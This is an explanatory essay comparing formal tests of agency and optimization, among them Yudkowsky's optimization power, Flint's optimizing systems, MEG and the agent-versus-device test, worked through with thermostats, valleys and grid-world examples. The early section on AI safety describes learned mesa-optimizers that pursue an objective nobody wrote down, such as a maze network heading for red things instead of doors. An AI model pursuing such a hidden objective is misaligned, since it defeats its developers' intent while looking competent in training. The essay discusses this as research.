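# Why tests of agency disagree about thermostats, bottle caps, rivers, evolution and markets

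## What a test of agency is, and why these five cases are hard

A test of agency is a rule that takes a description of a system and returns a verdict or score on whether it is an agent, an optimizer or something that pursues goals. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI safety researchers have proposed many such tests, which mostly agree about people and chess programs that plan ahead but disagree about much simpler things. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the same way if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the same thermostat, if it always switches correctly, the highest score possible for a system with two options. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, so even researchers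 who have worked together have proposed tests that disagree.

Five systems are particularly hard cases for tests of agency. A thermostat corrects errors by comparing the room's temperature with a setting and switching a heater on or off to reduce the difference. A bottle cap only constrains. It stays still and keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than an open neck would. A river valley channels rain from almost anywhere in its catchment to the same mouth, and if a tree falls across the stream, the water flows around it. Natural selection sorts variants, because types that leave more offspring become more common. Over enough generations, this has produced eyes and wings without anyone doing the sorting. A price system balances supply against demand. When buyers want more than sellers offer, the price rises until the two amounts roughly match. The people who trade have goals, but that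 does not mean the price system has one.

Each of the five cases shares a feature with a person pursuing a goal. A river and a market reach much the same end from many starting points, a thermostat responds to what it measures, natural selection goes through alternatives, and even a bottle cap makes one outcome far more likely than it would otherwise be. A test that treats one of these features as the mark of agency will count anything with that feature as an agent.

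### Why anyone wants such a test

Much of the recent interest in tests of agency comes from AI safety. Training a neural network is a search in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters and keeps the changes that improve a score. The resulting network may only follow rules of thumb, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warns that it could also run a search of its own, guided by an objective that no programmer wrote down. In the paper's example, a network learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to head for doors or to head for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, a network that had learned to head for red things would navigate competently to the wrong place.

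Anyone who wants to know whether training has produced such a thing needs a test for it, preferably one that works from the source code before anybody runs the program, as the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan urged. Kenton and colleagues want a test for a related purpose. Safety analysts draw diagrams of who decides what, and to achieve which outcome, then use them to work out incentives. If they put the agent in the wrong place in the diagram, they will get the incentives wrong too.

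The other motive, which is older and doesn't depend on AI, is to find out which things have goals at all. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, recall a long dispute over whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents. They study "as-if" agency, which means they leave open whether a thermostat is truly an agent and try to explain in what sense it behaves like one.

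These motives lead people to want different tests. Someone who screens trained networks for hidden optimization has little use for a test that also flags every thermostat. A theorist of as-if agency wants the thermostat to count as an agent, because a theory is easiest to check on the simplest case.

### Four words for different things

Some apparent conflicts between tests come from the vocabulary. Alex Altair notes that usage has not settled (*Optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents). Four terms need separating.

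Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as a physical system that moves from any point in a large set of starting states (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller target set, even after perturbations (disturbances along the way). Builders, bricks and a building site together form an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. Flint declines to say which part of a system does the optimizing. He thinks that no part of a tree does, and that insisting on an answer is like asking whether the star or the planet does the orbiting. Tests that judge a system by where it ends up are tests for optimizing systems. The best-known measure of how much optimization has taken place, from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, loosely fits here too. It depends on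 how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been without any optimization.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer strictly, as a part of a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside that part. This internal-search criterion concerns the algorithm a system runs, so behavior alone cannot satisfy it. Altair uses the word more loosely, for any region of a system that one can credit with the optimization, whether or not it contains a search.

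Goal-directedness is a matter of prediction, and it comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal. Each score is for one system and one goal, so the same mouse can score high for cheese and zero for the weather. The agent-versus-device test in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is also a test of goal-directedness, despite the word "agent", because it compares how well goal-based and rule-based descriptions predict behavior.

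"Agent" is the most contested of the four. Kenton and colleagues use an adaptation test, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. Other writers' minimum requirements vary widely. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites Russell and Norvig's AI textbook for a ranking of five kinds of agent, the simplest of which can include a thermostat. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes thermostats because they compare temperatures without appraising what they signify.

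Tests of agency can give different answers about a Go-playing network without contradicting one another, because they define different terms. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a policy network that could play well with no look-ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. By that test, the network is strongly goal-directed. The network, the board and a weaker opponent together are plausibly an optimizing system too, since play drifts toward a win for the network whatever the opponent tries. By the internal-search criterion, the network is not an optimizer unless training happened to build a search into it. Kenton and colleagues would not call the trained network an agent, because its policy is frozen, but they would call the network and its training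 process together an agent.

The thermostat conflict is harder to explain away, because Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as a possible elaboration of the same philosophical idea that MacDermott and colleagues set out to measure.

### Dennett's three stances

That idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Intentional Systems* (1971) imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. A player taking the physical stance would work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle but be far too laborious to be practical. People mostly take the physical stance toward a computer when it fails, for example when they predict that it won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

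From the design stance, the player needs to know the program and assumes that each part does its job, so the prediction fails if a part malfunctions. From the intentional stance, the player ignores the program as well, credits the machine with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (where the pieces stand), and works out the most rational move. This prediction fails if the machine malfunctions or is poorly designed. Dennett still thought the intentional stance was the best hope against the strongest chess computers of the day, which had become too complex for their own designers to follow from the design stance.

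For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict its behavior, and he did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The same person can consistently take the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the physical stance when repairing it.

This describes well what people do, but it gives no cut-off. Bennett points out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that one can explain a thermostat in the same terms, by saying that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was cold, wanted it warmer and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett's remedy is to require that a goal unify the behaviors it explains. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and probably nothing in its physiology ties those behaviors together and sets them apart from the rest. Their shared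 goal does, which justifies including it in the explanation.

The agent-versus-device test and MEG both put numbers on the stances, but they compare the intentional stance with different alternatives. Orseau and colleagues compare it with the physical stance. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly, so the physical description is better. MacDermott and colleagues compare the intentional stance with random guessing. Under MEG, a system's score would not drop even though a simple mechanical rule might predict the system just as well as a goal does.

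Orseau and colleagues exclude the design stance in a footnote, and MEG doesn't include it either. The omission probably matters for artifacts. Most people would say that a bottle cap is *for* keeping water in, meaning that its makers built it to do that. Hubinger and colleagues keep this idea by distinguishing a system's purpose, which is what it was built to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for.

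Other researchers have stopped comparing predictions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead check whether a system's dynamics are consistent with its holding certain beliefs and acting optimally on them. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) Some researchers reject behavior altogether as the evidence for agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that systems can behave alike but work very differently inside. Dennett would answer that the predictions are the same whatever one calls the machinery. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a network will do in a maze unlike those it trained on.

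### What a test needs before it can start

Before testing a physical object for agency, someone has to make several choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) call such a set of choices a frame and argue that every measurement of agency is relative to one. Across the various tests, there are five such choices.

The boundary determines what is inside the system. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The choice of boundary can decide whether a system passes the adaptation test. The thermostat alone fails, but the thermostat together with the people who designed it passes, because they would have built it differently for a different heater.

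The analyst next chooses the variables, the quantities that appear in the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this choice. The analyst must also label by hand which variables describe events, such as the mouse going left, and which describe the rules behind them, such as how slippery the floor is.

The baseline is what would have happened if the system were absent, inert or random. Yudkowsky's measure needs one to call an outcome improbable. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) write it as a default probability distribution, which can be read as what to expect if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. A reader commented under their post that having a taco is likely in Berkeley and unlikely in a desert, so the same taco indicates very different amounts of optimization in the two places. The commenter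 thought finding the right default was essentially the entire problem, which seems about right for tests of this kind.

The goal is the input most open to abuse, because some goal fits any system. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which can be described as having that temperature as its goal. McGregor and colleagues proved more generally that, within their framework, every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. A test therefore has to fix the goal in advance, restrict the candidate goals, or penalize complicated ones. Yudkowsky's version of the penalty requires that talk of goals shorten the description, so there is no need to say that a coin wants to land heads if one can say that it always does.

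Finally, the result of a test depends on the time span. Any of Flint's optimizing systems, if sealed in a chamber for long enough, runs out of power, decays and ends as a uniform gas, so there are no optimizing systems over an unlimited period. Flint suggests naming a finite horizon or assuming an outside source of power. In Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, Altair accepts that optimization may be a temporary property of the path a system takes.

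Not every test needs all five choices. The internal-search criterion needs no baseline, but someone must decide what counts as an objective "represented" in a set of numbers. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, in an argument that they describe as purely philosophical so far. That may be too strong. Speed also depends on the choice of reference frame, but two observers who use the same frame will agree on the speed. Similarly, when two tests disagree about a river, an analyst can rerun both with the same boundary, variables, baseline, goal and time span, as far as each can use them. If the tests then agree, the disagreement came from the analyst's choices, and if they still disagree, they are measuring different properties.

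## Tests that judge a system by where it ends up

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power and Flint's definition of an optimizing system both judge a system by its outcomes, so an analyst can apply either without knowing how the system works inside. Yudkowsky's measure requires knowing only where the system ended up, while Flint's definition also requires knowing what would happen if the system started elsewhere or were disturbed along the way. Most arguments about these tests concern what to compare the outcome with and which variables to count.

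### Optimization power

Suppose a panel has ten switches and a lamp that lights only when all ten are up, and the lamp is lit. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a four-step procedure for scoring an outcome like this. The analyst first ranks the possible outcomes in what Yudkowsky calls a preference ordering, which here puts lit above dark. The second step is to choose a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. The simplest measure counts each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 switch settings once. The third step is to find the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, which is 1 in 1,024. The last step is to take the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction, which gives an optimization power of 10 bits.

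Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been as good. At 20 bits, that share is about one in a million, as Yudkowsky notes in an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008). Logarithms keep the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

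The measure also scores outcomes that are good but not the best. Suppose the lamp gets brighter with every switch that goes up, and nine of the ten are up. Eleven settings are at least that good (the one with all ten up and the ten with exactly nine up), so the score is −log₂(11/1,024), or about 6.5 bits. Raising the last switch adds the other 3.5 bits, whether it doubles the light or makes a barely visible difference, because the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes.

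All of these numbers assume that every setting was equally likely to begin with. With the default distribution that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the formula becomes:

optimization power = −log₂(default probability of doing at least this well)

Suppose people tend to leave these switches up, so that each is up with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All ten are then up about 35% of the time by default, so the lit lamp scores only 1.5 bits. If each switch is up with probability 0.1 instead, the same lit lamp on the same panel scores 33 bits.

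Yudkowsky's essay contains both versions. He introduces the measure by counting, but then describes it as how improbable the outcome would be without optimization, which implies a default distribution. He also thinks people use their own abilities as a baseline without noticing. A solution doesn't seem improbable to someone who finds it obvious, even if a chimpanzee would never think of it. He suspects this is one reason many people were so unimpressed by the AI of 2008, which they compared with an ordinary person rather than with random noise.

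With the default distribution, we can also score an action whose result is uncertain, by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, the best scores 3 bits and the second best 2 bits, so an action that leads to each of these half the time scores 2.5 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were less happy with a measure that uses only rankings. They think that coming second out of three should count for more when second place is almost as good as first than when it is barely better than last. That requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. But many sets of numbers fit the same preferences, since doubling them all or adding a constant to each changes no choices. In one version they considered, based on work by the researcher John Wentworth, doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits. Their own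 version avoids this but depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. They did not find a measure that satisfied them.

A commenter on their review replied that optimization doesn't need utilities. An agent needs them to choose between a gamble on B or D and a gamble on A or E, because the choice depends on how much better each outcome is than the others. A process that only moves a system up a ranking needs just the ranking, so on this view Yudkowsky's measure is fine as it is.

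### What the number leaves out

Another reader of the review imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by the presser's own standards, and the other produces a taco. If the analyst counts all possible worlds, pressing the first button scores far more bits than pressing the second. Most of this gap comes from the choice of baseline. If the default is instead to press one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The scores still differ for the same effort because the formula doesn't include effort.

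Yudkowsky had met a similar complaint in 2008, when a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems to take less power than finding the highest of many. He answered that he was only trying to measure how small a target had been hit. The reader's question was about effort, he said, which depends on who is searching, because one mind may solve a problem with a short program when another can't solve it at all. He added that if a solution stopped counting once somebody had a mechanical procedure for finding it, playing checkers would take no optimization power, because a program can now play it perfectly.

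The separation seems right, but if the analyst ignores time and resources, the "best" method is usually to try every possibility, as a reader of *Optimization* remarked. In that essay, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. The analyst must then choose again what to count. In his example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue made one large effort, after which each win took them little work, whereas the machine had to work through each game separately.

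Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work, but the score measures only how improbable such a good outcome would be without one. To learn whether an optimizer was present, one has to compare how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer and without one. The agent-versus-device test makes a comparison of this kind. If any optimizer that could be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. A commenter who raised this problem compared the measure to p-values, which have the same flaw.

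Some readers worried instead that a score based on surprise would disappear once someone understood a machine completely, because nothing it did would surprise them. The machine would then seem to have stopped optimizing. One reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. The surprise is relative to a world without the robot. If the room would be tidy in that world only once in 2,048 times, a tidy room scores 11 bits, however well someone understands the robot. Instead of imagining that world, an experimenter can set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only once. This works well for a system that can be taken out of the room, but less well for one with no removable part.

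### Convergence on a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint treats the robot and the room as one system, so an analyst never has to imagine the robot's absence. The two form an optimizing system if and only if they converge on the target set from anywhere in the basin of attraction, even after perturbations.

Flint's first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The function is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2). At each step, the program multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. Starting from x = 1, the slope is −4, so x moves to 1.004. Once x is close to √2, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, so the error halves roughly every 43 steps. The program stops when the slope is nearly zero,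 by which time x is within a billionth of √2.

Flint is interested in what happens when somebody interferes. If a person with a debugger changes x to 5 while the program is running, the slope becomes 460, the next step takes x down to 4.54, and later steps bring it back to √2. Most programs don't recover this way. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using will probably crash the server or make it send the wrong page.

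The basin of attraction for Flint's program is smaller than he describes. He includes every number that the computer can store, but only some of them lead to √2. Starting points from 0.01 to 15.8 all do. A start at 0 gives a slope of zero, so the program stops immediately with the wrong answer, and a start at −1 leads to −√2. From 30, the first step overshoots to about −78, the next overshoots much further, and x never settles. This doesn't undermine the definition, because Flint stresses that every basin has an edge, but it shows that finding the edge can take some work, even for a program of a few lines.

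Flint's ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere inside it, even if someone moves or pushes it on the way down. Many other changes would stop it, such as putting a barrier in its path or reshaping it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target set and the range of starting positions stay the same, but now the ball gets past the barrier because the robot lifts it over. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with the lone ball near the weak end.

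### Where convergence fails

Flint gives two examples of systems that don't qualify. If someone moves one of the balls rolling around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so they don't tend toward any particular one. A satellite is more predictable than billiard balls, but after a nudge it follows a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one.

Both verdicts depend on which states the analyst counts as the target. Flint's claim that the billiard table has no robust dimensions is true only of the balls' positions. Friction stops the balls whatever anyone does to them, so a table of moving balls converges on the much smaller set of states in which nothing moves. One reader pointed out that drag gradually pulls the satellite down, so it converges on being scorched wreckage on the Earth's surface. With a rocket that corrects its course, it converges on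 its orbit instead.

Flint isn't consistent about the satellite either. Later in the essay, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. Such a loop draws nearby paths toward itself, but an undisturbed orbit doesn't, which is why he had excluded the satellite earlier. The exclusion is the better answer, provided the target is one particular orbit and the time span is too short for drag to matter.

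### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three scales for comparing optimizing systems. One is robustness, which measures how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but probably not if someone scrambles the memory that holds its code.

Duality is the extent to which the part of a system that does the optimizing can be separated from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, while a tree is not. Flint imagines a single tree in a sealed cube of space, 100 meters on each side, with soil and air. Whether the tree starts as a seed, a sapling or half-grown, the contents of the cube tend toward a full-size tree. Cutting off a branch changes the final shape but not the tendency, and the tree can grow a new trunk even after someone fells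 it. The tree's DNA is hard to single out as the optimizer, because every cell has a copy, so altering a few copies will barely affect the tree's growth, and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection isn't the optimizer here because it plays no part in this tree's growth, though it explains how such trees came to exist.

A rough sign of duality, Flint suggests, is that the system recovers when someone disturbs the object but breaks when someone disturbs the engine. A reader pointed out that an advanced AI would be an exception if its designers succeeded in making it survive the loss of a server or some corrupted data. Disturbing the engine would then not break the system, so it would fail to show Flint's sign even though it had an obvious engine.

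A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. The robot with the ball is highly retargetable. Flipping the sign in one of its calculations could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley, and it would overcome obstacles as well going up as it had going down. The square-root program is also highly retargetable, since changing the 2 to a 3 in its slope formula makes it find √3. A microscopic change generally won't make a ball without a robot roll somewhere else, because that would require digging. The tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

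This last scale comes closest to agency. Flint says that changes of this kind may point to something similar to an agent, because a person who can reset a system's target can make it work toward that person's own goals. But being easy to redirect also makes the robot fragile. One flipped bit in the wrong place could disable it, whereas few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling downhill. So a system can gain one kind of robustness and lose another, and there may be no single answer to which of two systems is more robust.

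### Objections to the definition

A later review of *The ground of optimization* argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A perturbation moves the system to another state. If that state is in the basin, the system will converge from there by definition, and if it isn't, the definition doesn't require it to converge. This is correct, and it means Flint's optimizing system is much the same as what mathematicians call a system with an attractor, as Flint acknowledges. The clause is still useful as practical advice, because disturbing a system is a good way to find out how far its basin extends.

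The same reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many possible worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Unless the definition requires this, the reviewer says, bacteria count as optimizing for infection and runaway global warming as optimizing for heat. Flint can accept this, since he says agents are only some of the optimizing systems, but it makes passing his test weak evidence of agency.

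A target set is also all or nothing, so it doesn't suit goals that are a matter of degree. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no set of final states to reach, because going faster would always be better. Yudkowsky's measure works for this goal because it needs only a ranking.

The definition requires the basin to be larger than the target set, but not by any particular amount, and analysts can inflate the difference. For example, an analyst could add to the square-root program ten on-off variables that play no part in the calculation, and an instruction that sets them all to zero in every round. The program would then have 1,024 times as many starting states but the same number of final ones. If one measures the strength of an optimizing system by the ratio of basin to target, the extra variables add 10 bits, though the program is no better at finding square roots. The reader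 who raised this problem suggested requiring the simplest adequate description of the system, but doubted that different analysts would then agree.

Flint partly answers this in his essay by requiring the states to be physical configurations of the whole machine, not abstract values chosen by the analyst. This rules out variables that exist only on paper, but not ten real memory cells that a program keeps clearing.

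Another difficulty comes from solvers that don't work by gradual improvement. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can take the derivative, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and get x = 3 in one step of algebra. It is hard to deny that this program solves an optimization problem, yet it has no running estimate that gets closer to the answer. Flint called the case fascinating, but asked why a definition shouldn't involve time. The objector replied that a problem such as "find the lowest point" doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if solving it had to involve time.

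An algebraic solver has a trajectory if we look at the hardware, as Flint recommends, because a physical computer takes time to do even one step of algebra. But if someone changes the equation to 2(x − 4) = 0 halfway through, the solver will answer 4 and never correct itself. Gradient descent recovers from this kind of disturbance, even though the two methods find the same minimum when undisturbed.

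### Does rising entropy count?

When one end of a metal bar is hot, the heat spreads until the whole bar has the same temperature. This happens from almost any starting pattern of temperatures, and warming one spot only delays it. The states of uniform temperature therefore look like a target set with a wide basin. More generally, any isolated system tends toward higher entropy, which roughly means toward the kinds of state that its particles can form in the most ways. If this counts as optimization, nearly everything is an optimizing system.

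Flint considers the largest case, the whole universe running down into a uniform gas. He argues that it doesn't qualify, or qualifies only very weakly, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to a uniform gas, so the target set is almost as large as the basin.

That depends on how one counts. Imagine 100 gas molecules in a box, where the target is to have between 40 and 60 of them in the left half. If the analyst counts only how many molecules are on the left, 21 of the 101 possibilities are in the target set. If the analyst instead tracks which half each molecule is in, about 96% of the possible arrangements are in it. Flint's reply works for the second way of counting, but on the first, the gas moves from a large set to a fairly small one.

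Counting every arrangement of particles would also exclude systems that Flint wants to include. A tree growing in a sealed chamber with its own power source gives off heat, and the chamber's total entropy rises. The particles can be arranged in more ways as a grown tree with warm surroundings than as a seed with the energy still stored. One of Flint's readers made this point with a mushroom and concluded that no closed physical system fits the definition.

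Requiring convergence only in the variables that someone cares about probably solves this problem. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the argument. Suppose that a switch will decide whether the world is saved, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires entropy to increase by at least as much elsewhere, for example in a photon of waste heat. The trade is worthwhile because people care about the switch and not about the photon. Similarly, the tree's height and branches converge while its waste heat spreads.

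This lets the tree count as an optimizer, but the metal bar counts again too, because its temperature is a reasonable thing to care about. Dovetail's researchers accept that consequence. They count systems with simple attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and look to agency to explain what makes the more interesting ones different.

### Improbable outcomes without convergence, and the reverse

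Yudkowsky measures how improbable an outcome was, while Flint's definition depends on whether a system converges, and neither property implies the other. If every number from 0 to 15.8 were equally likely by default, the chance of landing within a billionth of √2 would be about 1 in 8 billion, so a program that only prints the stored digits 1.414213562 would score 33 bits. Gradient descent would get the same score for an equally accurate answer. But if someone overwrites the stored number, the first program prints the wrong answer, while gradient descent returns to √2. The result of a billiards trick shot may also be extremely improbable, yet a nudge to one ball would ruin it.

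The ball in the valley shows that convergence doesn't guarantee a high score. Suppose the valley is 100 meters across, with a flat bottom 1 meter wide, and the ball is equally likely to start anywhere. If the baseline is that the ball stays where it starts, reaching the bottom has a probability of 1 in 100 and scores 6.6 bits. If the baseline is that the ball rolls down under gravity, reaching the bottom is certain and scores 0. And if the ranking puts the rim of the valley first and the bottom last, the score is 0 with either baseline, even though the ball converges on the bottom just as reliably.

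## Tests that ask whether a goal predicts behavior

The agent-versus-device test and maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) both measure how well a goal predicts a system's behavior. They use everything the system does along the way, whereas Yudkowsky's measure uses only the result. The main difference between them is that the agent-versus-device test compares the goal's predictions with those of a set of mechanical rules, while MEG compares them only with chance.

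### The agent-versus-device test

Orseau and colleagues consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step. A device, in their sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each output from what has happened so far. An observer rarely knows which rule a system follows, so the test averages over many rules:

M_d = sum over all rules of (weight of the rule) × (probability of the observed outputs under that rule)

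To describe the system as an agent, the test names a goal instead. It works out the best action for that goal at every step and assumes that the system takes it, except for some unknown rate of errors. It averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, and then over goals:

M_g = sum over all goals of (weight of the goal) × (probability of the observed outputs for a system pursuing that goal)

The weights in each sum add up to 1. The test starts by giving agents and devices equal odds, so Bayes' rule reduces to:

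P(agent | behavior) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

In the paper's experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid that contains walls and four colored balloons. There are four possible goals, one for each balloon, and each has a weight of 1/4. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and its last move (four kinds), so it can face 24 situations. Choosing one of four moves for each situation gives 4²⁴ deterministic rules, on the order of 10¹⁴. Devices can also make errors.

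Both averages have exact formulas. Suppose the system makes T moves, k of them are the best move for a certain goal, and no two moves ever tie for best. Then:

probability under the goal = (1/3)^(T−k) ÷ [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. For devices, the observer counts how often the system made each of the four moves in a given situation (n₁ to n₄, adding up to n):

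probability in one situation = 3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! ÷ (n + 3)!

Multiplying the results for all the situations gives M_d.

For example, a triangle already moving right might take 20 more steps right along an empty corridor, each the only best move toward the red balloon. The probability of those steps under that goal is 1/21. If the other balloons lie elsewhere, multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives an M_g of about 1/84. If the triangle is a device, it has responded to the same situation in the same way 20 times, so M_d is 3! × 20! ÷ 23!, or 1/1,771. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 95%.

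That probability is high for something that has only walked in a straight line, and it depends on the list of goals being short. With 1,000 equally weighted goals, only one of which favored these moves, M_g would be 1/21,000 and the probability would drop to about 8%.

### What the grid world showed

Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, in units called nats. A lower number means a better prediction, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

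| Behavior | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaching a balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

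Guessing each of the circling triangle's 25 moves at random from four options gives a total log loss of 25 × ln 4, or 34.7 nats. The balloon goals predict the moves less well than random guessing. The rules predict them far better, because the triangle keeps meeting the same few situations and responding to each in the same way. The odds in favor of the triangle being a device are nearly 300 million to one.

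The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The test still favors an agent because a device that reacts only to the next cell would have trouble reaching that balloon at all.

The wall-following test showed only that wanting a balloon is a poor explanation of the system's behavior. Orseau and colleagues say that one may be tempted to explain the behavior by saying that the system wants to avoid walls, but that a rule such as "turn right at a wall" makes it seem less like an agent. The test did not compare these two explanations, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

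The result for the triangle that appears to switch goals depends heavily on what the test allows an agent to do. The figure of 30.30 comes from a version in which agents can switch goals, with a probability that falls over time. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the figure rises to 92.14, and the test classifies the same path as a device's.

The test gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device. But pure guessing would have a total log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 moves, so neither description predicts the triangle's moves. The test has no third option, so it always favors one of the two descriptions.

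A system that is only weakly goal-directed can also get a probability near 1, because the probability measures how sure the observer should be that the goal is the better description, not how much better it is. If a goal predicts each move only 0.1 nats better than the rules do, the odds in its favor reach about 22,000 to one after 100 moves.

### What a goal should cost

In the general version of the test, each extra bit in the description of a rule or goal halves its weight. This matters because, for any system, there is some goal that fits its behavior. McGregor and colleagues proved the stronger result that any deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment. Their proof uses an environment in which doing anything else makes success impossible. So being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems that behave deterministically.

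Simon McGregor, who co-wrote the agent-versus-device test, now regards this result as a challenge to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a technical companion paper, questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in this way even in principle. One defense of the test is that a goal amounting to "make exactly these moves" is about as long as a list of the moves, so it has a tiny weight and predicts no better than a device that follows the same list. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that such a goal would often be a useful explanation. Still, the theorem shows that the weights determine the verdict, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the weights depend on the observer.

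Orseau and colleagues found no fully satisfactory weights. If the devices include every possible program, one of them is a general planner that takes a goal as data and works out what to do. This program can imitate any agent, so an agent description can never be better by more than the planner's length, however long the observer watches. Counting a program's running time as well as its length increases the penalty on the planner. But the test doesn't count planning time on the goal side, so nearly everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. This may work, but the idea of a goal gives no reason to choose two rather than another number.

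### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

To calculate MEG, the analyst first decides which variables are the system's choices and proposes a utility function that it might be pursuing. For every average utility that a system could achieve, good or bad, the analyst finds the most random policy (rule for choosing actions) that achieves it. The analyst then picks whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does, and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing:

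MEG = average of [log(probability that the policy gave to the action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)], added up over all decisions

MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policies so that they assume nothing about the system beyond how well it achieves the goal. They include every level of success because a system can pursue a goal incompetently.

In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or right. It sees where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The most random policies all go toward the cheese with some fixed probability, and the one that best predicts this mouse uses 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese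 is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they wanted. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. The score is zero for a system that acts completely at random and highest for one that always takes the uniquely best action. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

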